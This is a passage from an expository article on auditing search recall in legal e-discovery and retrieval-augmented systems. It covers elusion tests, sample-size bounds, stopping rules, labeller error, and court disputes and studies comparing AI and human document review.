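The *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) is a full template for parties that don't want to write a protocol from scratch. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published it with IEEE, an engineers' professional association. It takes the form of an agreement that a judge can sign, with appendices on testing filters, testing the review and handling privileged documents. Each test combines an estimate of the number of missed documents with a judgement of their importance. The template also sets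 out what the producing party must disclose, and a line-by-line commentary gives the legal reasons.

The template improves on the Broiler Chicken order mainly by testing the filters separately. In a companion guide, The Future Society/IEEE recommend sampling 400 of the documents that a keyword filter keeps and 6,000 of those it removes. For filters based on information such as dates, the sample of removed documents falls to 1,200. The parties can change these sizes to suit the case.

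In the same invented collection, the test might find 70 relevant documents among the 400 that the keywords kept and 75 among the 6,000 they removed.

relevant documents kept ≈ 200,000 × 70 / 400 = 35,000

relevant documents removed ≈ 800,000 × 75 / 6,000 = 10,000

The review found 27,000 of the approximately 45,000 relevant documents that existed before the keyword filter. Recall for the whole process is therefore about 60%, not the 77% that the Broiler Chicken formula gave. The filter's elusion was only 1.25%, but that rate applied to a very large pool of excluded documents.

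The guide treats these figures as evidence for a legal judgement and does not set a pass mark. It also warns that when relevant documents are extremely rare, any affordable sample may be too small to give a useful estimate of recall.

### How much to tell the other side

Peck considered the software easier to approve because MSL had promised to show the plaintiffs the training documents, which would let them spot bad labels before those labels affected millions of emails. He also cited the Sedona Conference's Cooperation Proclamation, in which the legal research group urges lawyers to settle such questions together. In his foreword to the model protocol, the retired magistrate judge John Facciola describes the underlying idea that lawyers do not betray a client by cooperating on a search if this saves the client money and gives up none of its rights.

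Producing parties have reasons to resist disclosure. Training sets and samples contain irrelevant documents that an opponent would normally have no right to see, and these may be commercially sensitive. Prompts can reveal how lawyers understand the case. *eDiscovery Today* expressed surprise that the Cerebras parties had agreed to disclose their prompts, since lawyers' working papers usually have legal protection. Disclosure can also start new disputes. The model protocol describes parties that chose software to save money and then had to defend positions nobody would have questioned in a manual review. If only parties that use better tools face the burden of disclosure, some will keep using the old ones.

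Cost is a stronger objection to reviewing more documents than to sampling them. MSL had spent or expected to spend about $350,000 on electronic discovery and proposed to cap the final review at another $200,000. At MSL's rate of $5 per document, a 3,000-document sample like the one in Broiler Chicken would cost $15,000, though a senior lawyer would probably charge more. LinkedIn already planned to check samples of the documents that aiR rejected, so calculating an elusion estimate would probably have added little work, although explaining and defending it to the plaintiffs could have cost much more.

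The Broiler Chicken order reduces the conflict by giving the opponent labels for the whole sample but copies only of missed documents that the opponent was entitled to anyway. The opponent can then repeat the arithmetic and judge how serious the omissions were, but cannot check whether the expert wrongly labelled a document as irrelevant. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) wrote that the order had received significant attention among e-discovery lawyers.

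Other federal courts have taken positions between Da Silva Moore and Schulte. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 order in litigation against Uber that required the parties to disclose recall and prevalence but set no minimum for either. In Andersen v. Stability AI (2025), a copyright case, the defendants proposed a protocol that did not mention validation, and the judge held that it should address validation meaningfully, according to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*.

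The timing of a request can therefore matter as much as its content. The Andersen parties were still arguing over their protocol, while the Schulte plaintiffs wanted more than an existing protocol required. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) presents Schulte as useful authority for parties that want to withhold these figures, and advises parties that want the figures to write the requirement into the protocol before discovery begins. Getting that requirement is harder for a party with few documents of its own, such as a group of subscribers suing a large company, because it has little to offer in return.

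## What a sample of excluded documents can prove

The sample of 2,399 excluded emails in Da Silva Moore had a two-point margin of error. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes how e-discovery lawyers became attached to that sample size. A two-point margin is 20,000 documents in a pool of a million, but it is for the worst case, when about half the pool is relevant. Samples of excluded documents usually contain few or no relevant ones, so they need a different calculation.

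*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) works out what a sample of excluded documents can establish and how many labels it takes. The results apply to any rule that splits a corpus into a retrieved set and an excluded pool, including a keyword filter, a legal review and the retriever in a retrieval-augmented model.

### Why labels on retrieved documents are not enough

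If an auditor labels every document that a search retrieved and none that it excluded, the labels will be the same whether all of the excluded documents are relevant or none are.

The auditor gets the same labels from both corpora, so any deterministic method of turning those labels into an upper limit on missed documents gives the same limit for both. To be correct for the corpus full of misses, that limit must be the size of the whole excluded pool, which is useless for the corpus with no misses. Methods that involve chance have the same problem, because a method that is right at least 95% of the time on the corpus full of misses must also report the whole pool at least 95% of the time on the other corpus. The retriever's scores and the unlabelled text don't help, because they are identical in both.

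An auditor can't use labels on retrieved documents to test how relevance changes below the cutoff. The auditor could reasonably assume that relevance declines with rank and estimate how much relevant material lies below it, but the estimate would be only as good as that assumption. The shop's exception, "Custom orders are final", decided the answer but ranked low because of its wording. Ragas's original scores and the confidence intervals in ARES also can't test what happens below the cutoff.

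### What a clean sample shows

The simplest useful audit is an elusion test that finds nothing. Let q be the share of the excluded pool that is relevant, and suppose the auditor labels n randomly chosen documents from that pool. The chance that none of them is relevant is (1 − q)ⁿ. The auditor chooses a tolerable risk of error, α, and looks for the largest q at which a clean sample would still occur with probability α:

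(1 − q)ⁿ = α, so q = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 2,400 documents sampled and α at 5%, q is about 0.125%. If the search excluded 1,000,000 documents, up to about 1,247 relevant ones may remain, at 95% confidence. If there were more, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no relevant documents. The formula treats the draws as independent, but an exact calculation for drawing without replacement lowers the limit by only about two documents. At 95% confidence, 3/n is a good quick estimate of q.

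Whether missing 1,247 relevant documents is acceptable depends on how many the search found. If it found 5,000, recall is at least 5,000 / 6,247, or about 80%. If it found 500, recall is at least 500 / 1,747, or about 29%.

In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, reviewers find 5 relevant documents among 383 sampled from a pool of 100,000, which suggests that between 400 and 3,000 remain in the pool. If the review had found 30,000 relevant documents, recall would be between about 91% and 99%. If it had found 4,000, the range would be about 57% to 91%.

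ACEDS recommends working backwards from the recall the parties want. If the review found 4,000 relevant documents and the target is 75%, it can have missed at most 1,333, so elusion must be below 1.33%. A sample of 1,078 excluded documents would support that if no more than seven were relevant.

Finding even one relevant document in a small sample can also greatly raise the upper limit on how many were missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider 300 documents sampled from a pool of 70,000, with the risk of error set at 2.5%. If the sample contains no relevant documents, the limit is 853. It rises to 1,287 if the sample contains one and to 1,668 if it contains two.

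### Sampling both pools

These recall figures assume that the auditor knows how many relevant documents the search found. In a large review, that would mean checking the whole retrieved set. The auditor can instead sample the retrieved set as well, then combine a low figure for the documents found with a high figure for those missed:

recall ≥ lowest plausible number found / (lowest plausible number found + highest plausible number missed)

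In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The auditor labels 500 of the selected sentences, and 100 are relevant. The best estimate is that the filter found 6,000 relevant sentences, but the lower limit is 4,983. The auditor also labels 300 excluded sentences and finds none relevant, so the upper limit on misses is 853. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / 5,836, or about 85%. Each limit has a 2.5% risk of being wrong, so the risk that either is wrong is at most 5%.

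In the invented Broiler Chicken example, the estimated recall was 77%. Applying this method to its three samples, with the 5% risk split equally among them, gives a lower limit of about 72%.

Sampling the whole corpus to estimate recall directly usually requires much more labeling. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes a sample of about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the corpus is relevant, the auditor would have to label about 38,500 documents to find that many.

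### Whether a better audit could use fewer labels

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that an audit cannot greatly reduce the work of ruling out misses by choosing each document based on the previous labels or by concentrating on documents just below the cutoff.

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a search missed fewer than m relevant documents in a pool of N₀ excluded documents. The probability that the audit passes the search must be at most δ if m or more were missed, and at least 1 − β if none were. The second requirement rules out an audit that fails every search.

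The proof starts from a pool with no relevant documents and hides m relevant ones at random places in it.

1. An audit that labels T documents in the pool has at most an mT / N₀ chance of reaching any of the hidden ones.
2. If it reaches none, the auditor gets exactly the same labels as when nothing was missing, and passes the search just as before.
3. The chance of a wrong pass is therefore at least (1 − β) − mT / N₀. This must not exceed δ, which gives T ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N₀ / m.

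T is the average number of labels if that number varies between audits. The argument holds even if the auditor can choose documents in any order and label the entire retrieved set without counting those labels toward T. The table applies the argument to a pool of 1,000,000 documents, with δ and β both at 5%, and compares the minimum with a simple random sample that comes out clean.

| Claim to establish | Minimum labels for any audit | Labels for a simple random sample |
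|---|---:|---:|
| Fewer than 1,000 missed | 900 | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 100 missed | 9,000 | 29,500 |
| Fewer than 10 missed | 90,000 | 259,000 |
| Fewer than 4 missed | 225,000 | 527,000 |
| None missed | 900,000 | 950,000 |

A better design could reduce the number of labels needed here by at most about two thirds. With any design, cutting the number of possible misses to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many labels. This holds until the sample becomes a large part of the pool.

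Proving that a search missed something can take little work. An auditor who suspects that the central bank's dissents are missing from the results can search for the word "dissent" and may find one within a minute, which is enough to prove an omission. But if the extra search finds nothing, the auditor has learned little about the rest of the pool, because that search could have the same weakness as the original one.

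### One question to a retrieval-augmented model

The numbers become much worse for a single question, which may have only a handful of relevant passages. Suppose the retriever returned 16 relevant passages and missed four among a million, so its true recall is 80%. The chance that a random sample of 2,400 excluded passages contains any of the four is

1 − (1 − 2,400 / 1,000,000)⁴ ≈ 1%

The sample will almost certainly contain no relevant passages. The auditor could then conclude only that at most 1,247 relevant passages are missing, so recall is at least 16 / 1,263, or 1.3%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four missing passages, the auditor would have to label about 527,000 passages, more than half the pool. At one passage a minute, that would take over four years of full-time work.

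An elusion test of the size lawyers use can't show that a retriever found the evidence for one question in a large corpus. It can work in a small corpus, because the share of the pool that has to be labelled depends mainly on the number of misses, and the same share of a smaller pool is fewer labels. In a staff handbook of 1,000 chunks, about 527 would have to be labelled for a 95% chance of finding at least one of four missed passages, and labelling all 1,000 might be simpler.

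An auditor could also shrink the pool with a date filter. If only documents published after the central bank's announcement can be relevant, the filter might reduce a million chunks to 2,000, and about 1,050 labels would be enough. But the result would then depend on the filter. The audit would miss an earlier speech that explained the dissenters' reasons, just as the Broiler Chicken test missed documents that the keywords had removed.

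Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose treating each question-passage pair as one item. An audit can then cover many questions at once, but the overall limit doesn't apply to any single question.

### Systems that change

All these limits rest on two assumptions: the developer fixes the system before seeing the audit labels, and the labels are correct.

Suppose an audit finds two missed passages and the developer changes the retriever until it returns both. Repeating the audit with the same sample would give a clean result, but only because the developer had adjusted the system to that sample. The old labels are still useful for finding faults, but estimating a new limit on missed passages requires a new sample.

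To avoid the problem, *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013) recommends choosing the size of the final sample only after the system is finished. The team first builds and tunes the system however it likes. Once it declares the system finished, it chooses the sample size, labels the sample and runs the test once. Choosing the size last also saves labels, since a system that comfortably exceeds its target needs a smaller sample to prove it.

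A developer who wants to compare several versions can list them in advance and divide the risk of error among them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that showing elusion is at most 1% takes 299 clean labels for one version, or 528 for each of ten versions.

An audit describes the index only on the date the sample was drawn. If a news service adds 5,000 chunks overnight, none of them could have been in the previous day's sample. Without further assumptions, the auditor has to count every new chunk that the retriever excludes as a possible miss, which could raise the limit from 1,247 to about 6,250. New chunks can also push relevant older ones out of the top k. The developer would need to keep a copy of the audited index for anyone to check the result. If the developer changes the chunk size, the labelled chunks no longer exist in the index, and the audit has to start again.

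Agents are even harder to hold fixed, because two runs of the same question can use different queries and exclude different passages. An auditor can save the searches from one run and sample the passages they missed, but the result applies only to that run.

### Labels that are wrong

Labelling half a million passages is realistic only with a language model. Language models and human reviewers both make mistakes, and human reviewers often disagree about relevance.

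Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a correction for relevant passages that the labeller overlooks. If the labeller recognises each relevant passage with probability at least s, and its errors on different passages are independent, the auditor divides the limit by s. If s is 0.7, the limit rises from 1,247 missed documents to 1,782, and guaranteed recall for the review that found 5,000 falls from 80% to 74%.

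The value of s is hard to establish because it has to hold for every kind of relevant passage in the excluded pool, and an ordinary accuracy test gives only an average. Testing the labeller on retrieved passages would probably overstate s, because passages that a retriever finds easily may also be easy for a language model to recognise. If the retriever missed an exception because of its indirect wording, the labelling model may well miss it too. A model that never recognises such exceptions would find none in the sample, however many the retriever had missed.

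False alarms make the limit too high. A model that wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant passages as relevant would flag about 24 in a sample of 2,400 that contains no relevant passages. Accepting those labels without checking them would raise the limit from 1,247 to about 14,000. People can correct this with little work by reading the 24 flagged passages, but that would not find any relevant passages the model had missed among the unflagged ones.

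When the auditor samples both pools, false alarms can also make recall look better than it is, because they inflate the number of relevant documents the search seems to have found. Dividing by s does not fix that, so the auditor would also need a limit on the false-alarm rate, or people to settle the doubtful labels.

### When a continuous review can stop

In many legal and medical reviews, the software keeps learning from each new batch of labels until someone decides to stop. A common approach is to estimate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target.

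*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that a review tends to end too early if it stops as soon as a sample-based estimate of recall reaches the target. The estimate varies by chance, so it can reach the target before the true recall does. In the paper's simplest example, every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. The reviewers mark ten random documents in advance and stop when they have come across five of them. In a large collection, their average recall at that point is about 45%.

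Repeated elusion tests have the same fault. Some teams sample the unread documents when the review seems complete, resume reviewing if the sample contains any relevant ones, and test again later. If an inadequate review has a 5% chance of passing each test and doesn't improve between tests, its chance of passing at least one of five is 23%.

Lewis and colleagues solve the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance. Before the review, the team labels random documents until it has a chosen number of relevant ones. The review then continues until reviewers have come across a set number of those. For 95% confidence of at least 80% recall, the options include:

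| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find before stopping |
|---:|---:|
| 14 | 14 |
| 22 | 21 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 158 | 135 |
| 457 | 380 |

The row for 14 is easy to check. The chance that all 14 are among the first 80% of relevant documents found is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, so reviewers who stop only after finding all 14 will fall short of 80% recall less than 5% of the time. Thirteen would be too few, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5%. Reviewers can check their progress as often as they like, because the stopping point does not depend on an estimate that changes from batch to batch.

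The smallest sample often requires more labeling than a larger one, because a team that waits to find all 14 documents may spend a long time looking for the last one. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of a collection of about 161,000 news articles, with 100 random samples of each size. For one topic, the worst case with 14 relevant documents required about 152,000 labels, nearly the whole collection. For another, the worst case with 14 required 14 times as many labels as the worst case with 30.

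The method can also set the cutoff on a search engine's ranking, so in principle a developer could use it to choose k. The obstacle is again that relevant chunks are rare. If a question has 20 relevant chunks in a million, the developer would have to label about 670,000 random chunks, on average, to find 14 of them. The rule also assumes that the collection is fixed and the sample is labeled correctly. Lewis and colleagues leave to future research the cases where the collection grows during a review or reviewers disagree.

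Many teams use stopping rules that take less work but come with no guarantee. *When to stop reviewing* describes one that estimates the total from a small sample. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen studies are relevant, the team expects about 500 in a collection of 10,000 and stops when it has found that many. But the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 1,130. If it were 1,130, the team would stop at 44% recall, and if it were 160, the team would read the whole collection without reaching 500.

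Other rules end the review when relevant documents become scarce, or use the software's relevance scores to estimate how many remain. Yang and colleagues tested ten versions of such rules on 450 simulated reviews. Their own best rule had the smallest average error across five recall targets, but its typical error was about 21 percentage points at the 70% target.

A setting labelled "confidence" may not guarantee how often reviews reach their target. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) warns that its confidence setting is not the proportion of reviews that will do so. Readers often can't tell which stopping rule a team used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, a survey of published research reviews, found that 57 of the 96 reviews that let software exclude studies did not specify when they had stopped.

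### Stopping when the conclusion is settled

A recall target can keep reviewers reading after the answer is clear. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) tested a rule that uses the review's conclusion to decide when to stop. The reviews assessed whether a medical test met an accuracy threshold, such as detecting more than 75% of cases. After each relevant study, the software updated its estimate of the test's accuracy. It stopped once the estimate was more than one margin of error above or below the threshold.

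Across 135 review questions, the conclusion-based rule reached the same conclusion about the share of cases detected as the full evidence did 93% of the time, with an average recall of 42%. For the rate of false alarms, it agreed 97% of the time, with a recall of 31%. A rule that stopped at 70% recall agreed on detection 89% of the time. The conclusion-based rule did better partly because it never stopped early on 22% of the detection questions, so it used all the evidence on those and necessarily agreed.

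*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), by the same researchers, extends the idea to searches in which one document can settle the matter, such as an earlier invention that invalidates a patent. The searcher continues only while the chance that the next document is decisive, multiplied by the value of removing all remaining uncertainty, exceeds the cost of reading it. Suppose the searcher starts with a 50% chance that such a document exists, and the search so far had a 90% chance of finding it if it does. If the search has found nothing, the chance that the document exists falls to about 9%.

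This is closer than a recall target to the idea of a material omission. But the 90% is based on where decisive documents have ranked in the past, so the method relies on an assumption that can't be checked with labels on retrieved documents. If a retriever ranks an unusually worded exception 50,000th, a searcher following the rule could stop long before reaching it.

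## Studies of recall and elusion checks in real reviews

The formulas for recall and elusion treat every label as correct. In a real review, lawyers supply the labels, and they often know where a document came from and which answer would help their client. Several researchers have therefore checked a review's apparent success against a second, more independent measurement, and the second figure was often much lower.

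### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, ran an experiment on document searches for a San Francisco rail lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20% on average. The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals turned these into keyword queries, and the lawyers graded the results and asked for as many further searches as they wanted. A search ended only when the lawyer confirmed in writing that it had found at least 75% of the relevant documents.

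For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have needed too many labels. Blair and Maron instead sampled groups of unretrieved documents that they expected to contain many relevant ones. As Blair explained in *STAIRS Redux* (1996), they built these groups from the successful queries. If a query required four words, they looked for documents with exactly three, two or one of them. This gives 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 groups, none of which overlaps with the query's results. The lawyers labelled the samples without knowing that they were not ordinary search results.

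Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7% across the 40 requests measured. These figures and the 20% average are estimates of the highest possible recall, because the calculation ignores any relevant documents outside the sampled groups. A targeted search of this kind can show that a review's recall was low, but not that it was high. Blair warns that an evaluator who makes little effort to find missed documents will report high recall.

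The wording of a document often depended on who wrote it. People who wrote critically about an accident called it an "accident", while those involved in it, and perhaps to blame, tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A search for "accident" would therefore favour the critics' side. Another query used the phrase "trap correction", but Blair and Maron found that other documents called the same thing the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours searching for these other names and stopped because they ran out of time.

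In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) replied that 20% recall was normal for such a precise search. In Medlars, a medical database that experts indexed by hand, narrow searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as the lawyers' results. Broad searches reached 89% recall, but precision fell to 20% and users had to look through 500 to 600 items. Salton also objected that Blair and Maron had favoured manual indexing without testing it on the same documents.

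These are good objections to the case for manual indexing, but they do not explain why the lawyers, who wanted 75% recall and could have asked for broader searches, believed they had already reached it. The study covered only two lawyers and one collection, so the 20% figure does not predict recall in other reviews, especially those that use newer software.

### Two recall estimates for one review

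Researchers used documents from a lawsuit in Ireland to evaluate the elusion test. The administrators of a failed insurance company were suing its former auditors and had to search more than 300 million documents. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared two tools on the same part of that collection, one developed by Grossman and Cormack and the other a leading commercial product. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* reports that the test collection contained 169,000 documents and that the commercial product was Relativity's.

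Grossman and Cormack's tool did better on recall, precision, effort and cost, according to the abstract in eDiscovery Today's *Three New TAR Articles* (2024). Both co-wrote the paper, so they had an interest in that result. The comparison of recall estimates depends less on which tool did better, because the researchers applied both estimation methods to the commercial tool.

They estimated elusion as the vendor instructed, sampling only unread documents and assuming that every document marked relevant was correctly labelled.

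For the stratified estimate, they also sampled documents that reviewers had read, and they counted relevant documents that either tool had found:

recall = relevant documents this tool found / (relevant documents either tool found + relevant documents that reviewers mislabelled + relevant documents nobody read)

In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues report both estimates for six categories of documents. The reviewers were experienced barristers who worked mainly in pairs. For each category, the pair that had done the review labelled an elusion sample, and a different pair then repeated the test.

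| Category | Stratified estimate | Elusion estimate, same reviewers | Elusion estimate, different reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

The elusion estimates averaged about 70% with the same reviewers and 69% with different ones, compared with 57% for the stratified estimate. But the gap varied too much across categories to correct an elusion estimate by subtracting a fixed amount. With the same reviewers, the elusion estimate ranged from 32 points above the stratified estimate in category 9 to 14 points below it in category 4.

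ACEDS reports larger gaps between the elusion and stratified estimates from the paper by O'Halloran and colleagues. Its five elusion estimates match those for categories 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in the table, but its stratified estimates are lower. The largest difference is in category 3, where ACEDS gives 69% and Harbison and colleagues give 88%. ACEDS also leaves out category 4, where the original reviewers' elusion estimate was too low. The gaps in categories 1, 7 and 9 exceed 20 points in both sets of figures, so the elusion estimates there are too high whichever set is right.

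The invented Broiler Chicken example shows how such gaps can arise. Reviewers marked 30,000 documents relevant, and the three samples together gave a recall of 77%. An elusion estimate, with 6,000 relevant documents in the unread pool, would give 83% (30,000 / 36,000). It is higher because it counts all 30,000 documents as relevant, although 3,000 are not, and leaves out 2,000 relevant documents that a reviewer rejected. If a stricter lawyer labeled the elusion sample and marked 20 of its 2,000 documents relevant instead of 80, the estimated number of misses would fall from 6,000 to 1,500. Estimated recall would rise to 95%, although the review itself had not changed.

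Some American judges now reject elusion samples as the only check. An ACEDS article by a consultant who has advised plaintiffs cites two cases, one against Uber and one about insulin prices, in which defendants proposed elusion samples. In both, the court required samples of all three groups, as in Broiler Chicken. The judge in the insulin case wrote in 2025 that the defendant's method risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

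### How reviewers label discarded documents

Harbison and colleagues think strict labelling explains much of the overestimate. Reviewers who test their own side's excluded pool have an incentive to find few relevant documents, because each one they find lowers the reported recall. Category 6 was vaguely defined, and its estimated recall was 98% and 100% in the two elusion tests. The researchers conclude that the vague definition let reviewers justify marking almost every sampled document irrelevant. In category 10, estimated recall was 89% using one pair's labels and 15% using the other pair's.

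The incentive is plausible, but these tests don't isolate it. Isolating it would require the same people to label the same documents with and without knowing their source. Ordinary disagreement could also produce large swings, because each label in an elusion sample stands for many unread documents.

The barristers disagreed often even during the main review. Each reviewer also labelled a tenth of a partner's documents, and agreement within pairs ranged from 56% to 97%. Of the two pairs who reviewed category 1, at different times, one agreed on 89% of the shared documents and the other on 56%. Lawyers who knew the case well checked five of the reviews, but they agreed with the reviewers no more often than the reviewers agreed with each other.

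Many of the disagreements were serious. In one test, pairs of reviewers gave each document one of four grades, from strongly relevant to not relevant. For category 4, the two reviewers were at least two grades apart on a fifth of the documents.

Some reviewers also drifted from the original definition of relevance. In a four-person review of category 5, the software sent everyone batches of similar documents, with fewer relevant ones as the review went on. In their 35th batches, three reviewers marked 3%, 25% and 59% of the documents relevant, while the fourth marked all of them. That reviewer had developed a much broader idea of relevance and kept marking documents relevant long after the others had finished. If a team stopped when relevant documents became scarce, its stopping point would depend on who was reading.

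Blair and Maron had found almost perfect consistency when they sent the same documents to their lawyers more than once. But each of those lawyers was judging documents against a request they had written themselves, while the barristers were applying someone else's definition, which left more room for them to differ.

To remove the incentive, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, propose having reviewers label the test documents during the review without knowing which ones they are, so that they can't apply a stricter standard to them. Blair and Maron's disguised samples and the mixed samples in Broiler Chicken had the same purpose. Cormack and colleagues then compare the software-assisted review with what reviewers would have found by reading everything.

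Blind mixing does not make reviewers agree on what is relevant, and adding many discarded documents to ordinary batches could make them more likely to lose track of the definition of relevance. Harbison and colleagues had the impression that low-ranked documents had this effect in the Irish tests, where the commercial tool deliberately included them in the batches.

### The dispute over 88% and 64% recall

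In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave reported that Relativity aiR, the generative AI tool LinkedIn used in Schulte, had found 88% of the relevant documents in a collection, while a review with an older Relativity tool had found 64%. The older tool learned from the labels of a 24-person review team. Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time and the team's review took 1,123 hours.

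Both reviews covered 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Keeling's *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website, describes the collection as deliberately difficult. To count as relevant, a document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Merely mentioning opioids or drug sales was not enough.

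An expert then labelled 1,000 random documents from the whole collection without knowing how either review had classified them. The expert marked 73 as relevant, of which aiR had found 64 and the older review 47. aiR also selected more irrelevant documents, so its precision was 29%, compared with 39% for the older review.

The study also gives a clear example of a misleading elusion test. The older review reported 100% recall because its test found no relevant documents in the unread pool. Keeling's team, quoted by ACEDS, explained that the contract reviewers had read some relevant documents and wrongly rejected them, so those documents were not in the pool that the test sampled. The team attributed the 64% to the whole process, including the reviewers, rather than to the software alone.

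In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) give three arguments that the 88% and 64% figures are not comparable.

- The two processes did different jobs. The older process kept a document only if the software selected it and a contract reviewer also marked it relevant. Everything that aiR selected counted as found, with no human check.
- The contract reviewers, the lawyer who wrote the AI's instructions and the expert had different ideas of relevance. A higher score could mean that the lawyer's idea was closer to the expert's, and not that the technology was better.
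- The two results balance recall and precision differently. The 88% includes documents that aiR had classed as "marginal" or as errors, which raises recall but adds irrelevant documents.

They reanalysed Redgrave's data to compare both tools on the same task. In one comparison, a document counted as found only if the contract reviewers had also marked it relevant. In the other, every document the tool selected counted as found.

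| Recall against the expert's labels | Generative AI (aiR) | Older tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contract reviewers make the final decision | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool makes the final decision | 88% | 97.2% |

The first row supports their argument well. The contract reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no tool could have achieved recall much above 64% once the reviewers' decisions were applied. In the comparison that produced the headlines, those rejections counted against the older process but not against aiR.

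The 97.2% recall in the second row is much less impressive than it looks, because the older tool had put 34,409 documents, 76% of the collection, in front of the reviewers. A random selection of that size would have a recall of about 76%. If the producing party handed over everything the tool selected, only about 9% of it would be relevant. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that a review of this kind would probably cost too much to be reasonable. They also conclude that aiR did not outperform the older tool on either job. On the second job, however, aiR reached 88% recall with less than a third as many documents.

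Their stronger evidence comes from a third method, S-CAL, which they had published in 2016. They trained it on the contract reviewers' labels for 2,000 documents and tested it on the expert's sample. S-CAL roughly matched aiR at both of aiR's usable settings, and it also lets a user choose points between them. Once the documents were in the right format, S-CAL took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware.

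At the pace of Redgrave's review team, labeling 2,000 documents would take roughly 50 to 65 hours of reading, compared with the 18 hours a lawyer spent on aiR. The full cost comparison also depends on Relativity's prices, which the company declined to give Cormack and Grossman.

Cormack and Grossman also used Jaccard similarity to measure how closely each set of labels matched the expert's. The overlap was 0.32 for the contract reviewers and 0.36 for S-CAL, so S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly more than the people who had trained it did. For aiR, the overlap was 0.28 at the setting that gave 88% recall and 0.42 at a stricter setting, the highest of the four. So aiR applied a difficult legal standard well, though the gap between 88% and 64% exaggerates its advantage. In earlier studies they cite, the overlap was 0.16 to 0.35 between different professional reviewers, and 0.60 to 0.81 when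 one archivist labelled the same documents twice.

Keeling's team later showed the expert the AI's reasoning for 151 close calls that the expert had marked irrelevant, and the expert changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron calculates that the original labels missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%, if those changes were right. But the expert may have accepted incorrect explanations, and nobody tested whether the AI's explanations could also lead the expert to change a relevant label to irrelevant. The original labels are the better basis for comparing the tools because the expert made them without seeing either tool's answers.

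Both sides had an interest in the result. Relativity published Keeling's account of the study on its own website, and Cormack and Grossman were defending methods they had developed. Redgrave still deserves credit for drawing a random sample from the whole collection, using a blind expert and disclosing that the elusion test had failed. The firm also gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who could not have made their case without it. But Redgrave kept its AI instructions confidential, so others can't repeat that part of the experiment. The data also come from a single case about a widely publicised subject, which may have made the review easier for a language model.

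### A blind check of an AI screener

Researchers outside law have also begun to check AI selection with blind labels. For *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of research on AI-written code, Kadam (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 screen the titles and abstracts of 6,942 papers. The model passed on any paper it was unsure about. An engineer who was not an author then labelled a random sample of 322 papers without seeing the model's decisions.

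The model had excluded two of the 53 papers that the engineer would have included, a false-exclusion rate of 3.8%. With so few papers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 13%. The sample came from all the screened papers, not just the rejected ones, so it measured recall directly and did not reveal to the engineer which papers the model had excluded.

The engineer and the model agreed on 91.4% of the sample and disagreed on about 28 papers. Kadam reviewed all of the model's screening decisions and overturned none. The engineer may have been wrong about those 28, since Kadam settled the disagreements in discussion with the engineer. But a person who sees a model's answer first may also be inclined to accept it, and an author's own review can't rule that out.

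The review lost more papers at other steps. Kadam separately checked 21 journals and conferences and found that the original database search had returned 55 relevant papers and missed 16, a recall of about 77%. Kadam later added papers found through this check, but 687 of the 1,777 papers sought in full text were unavailable and dropped out unassessed.

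## Trials of coverage audits on retrieval-augmented models

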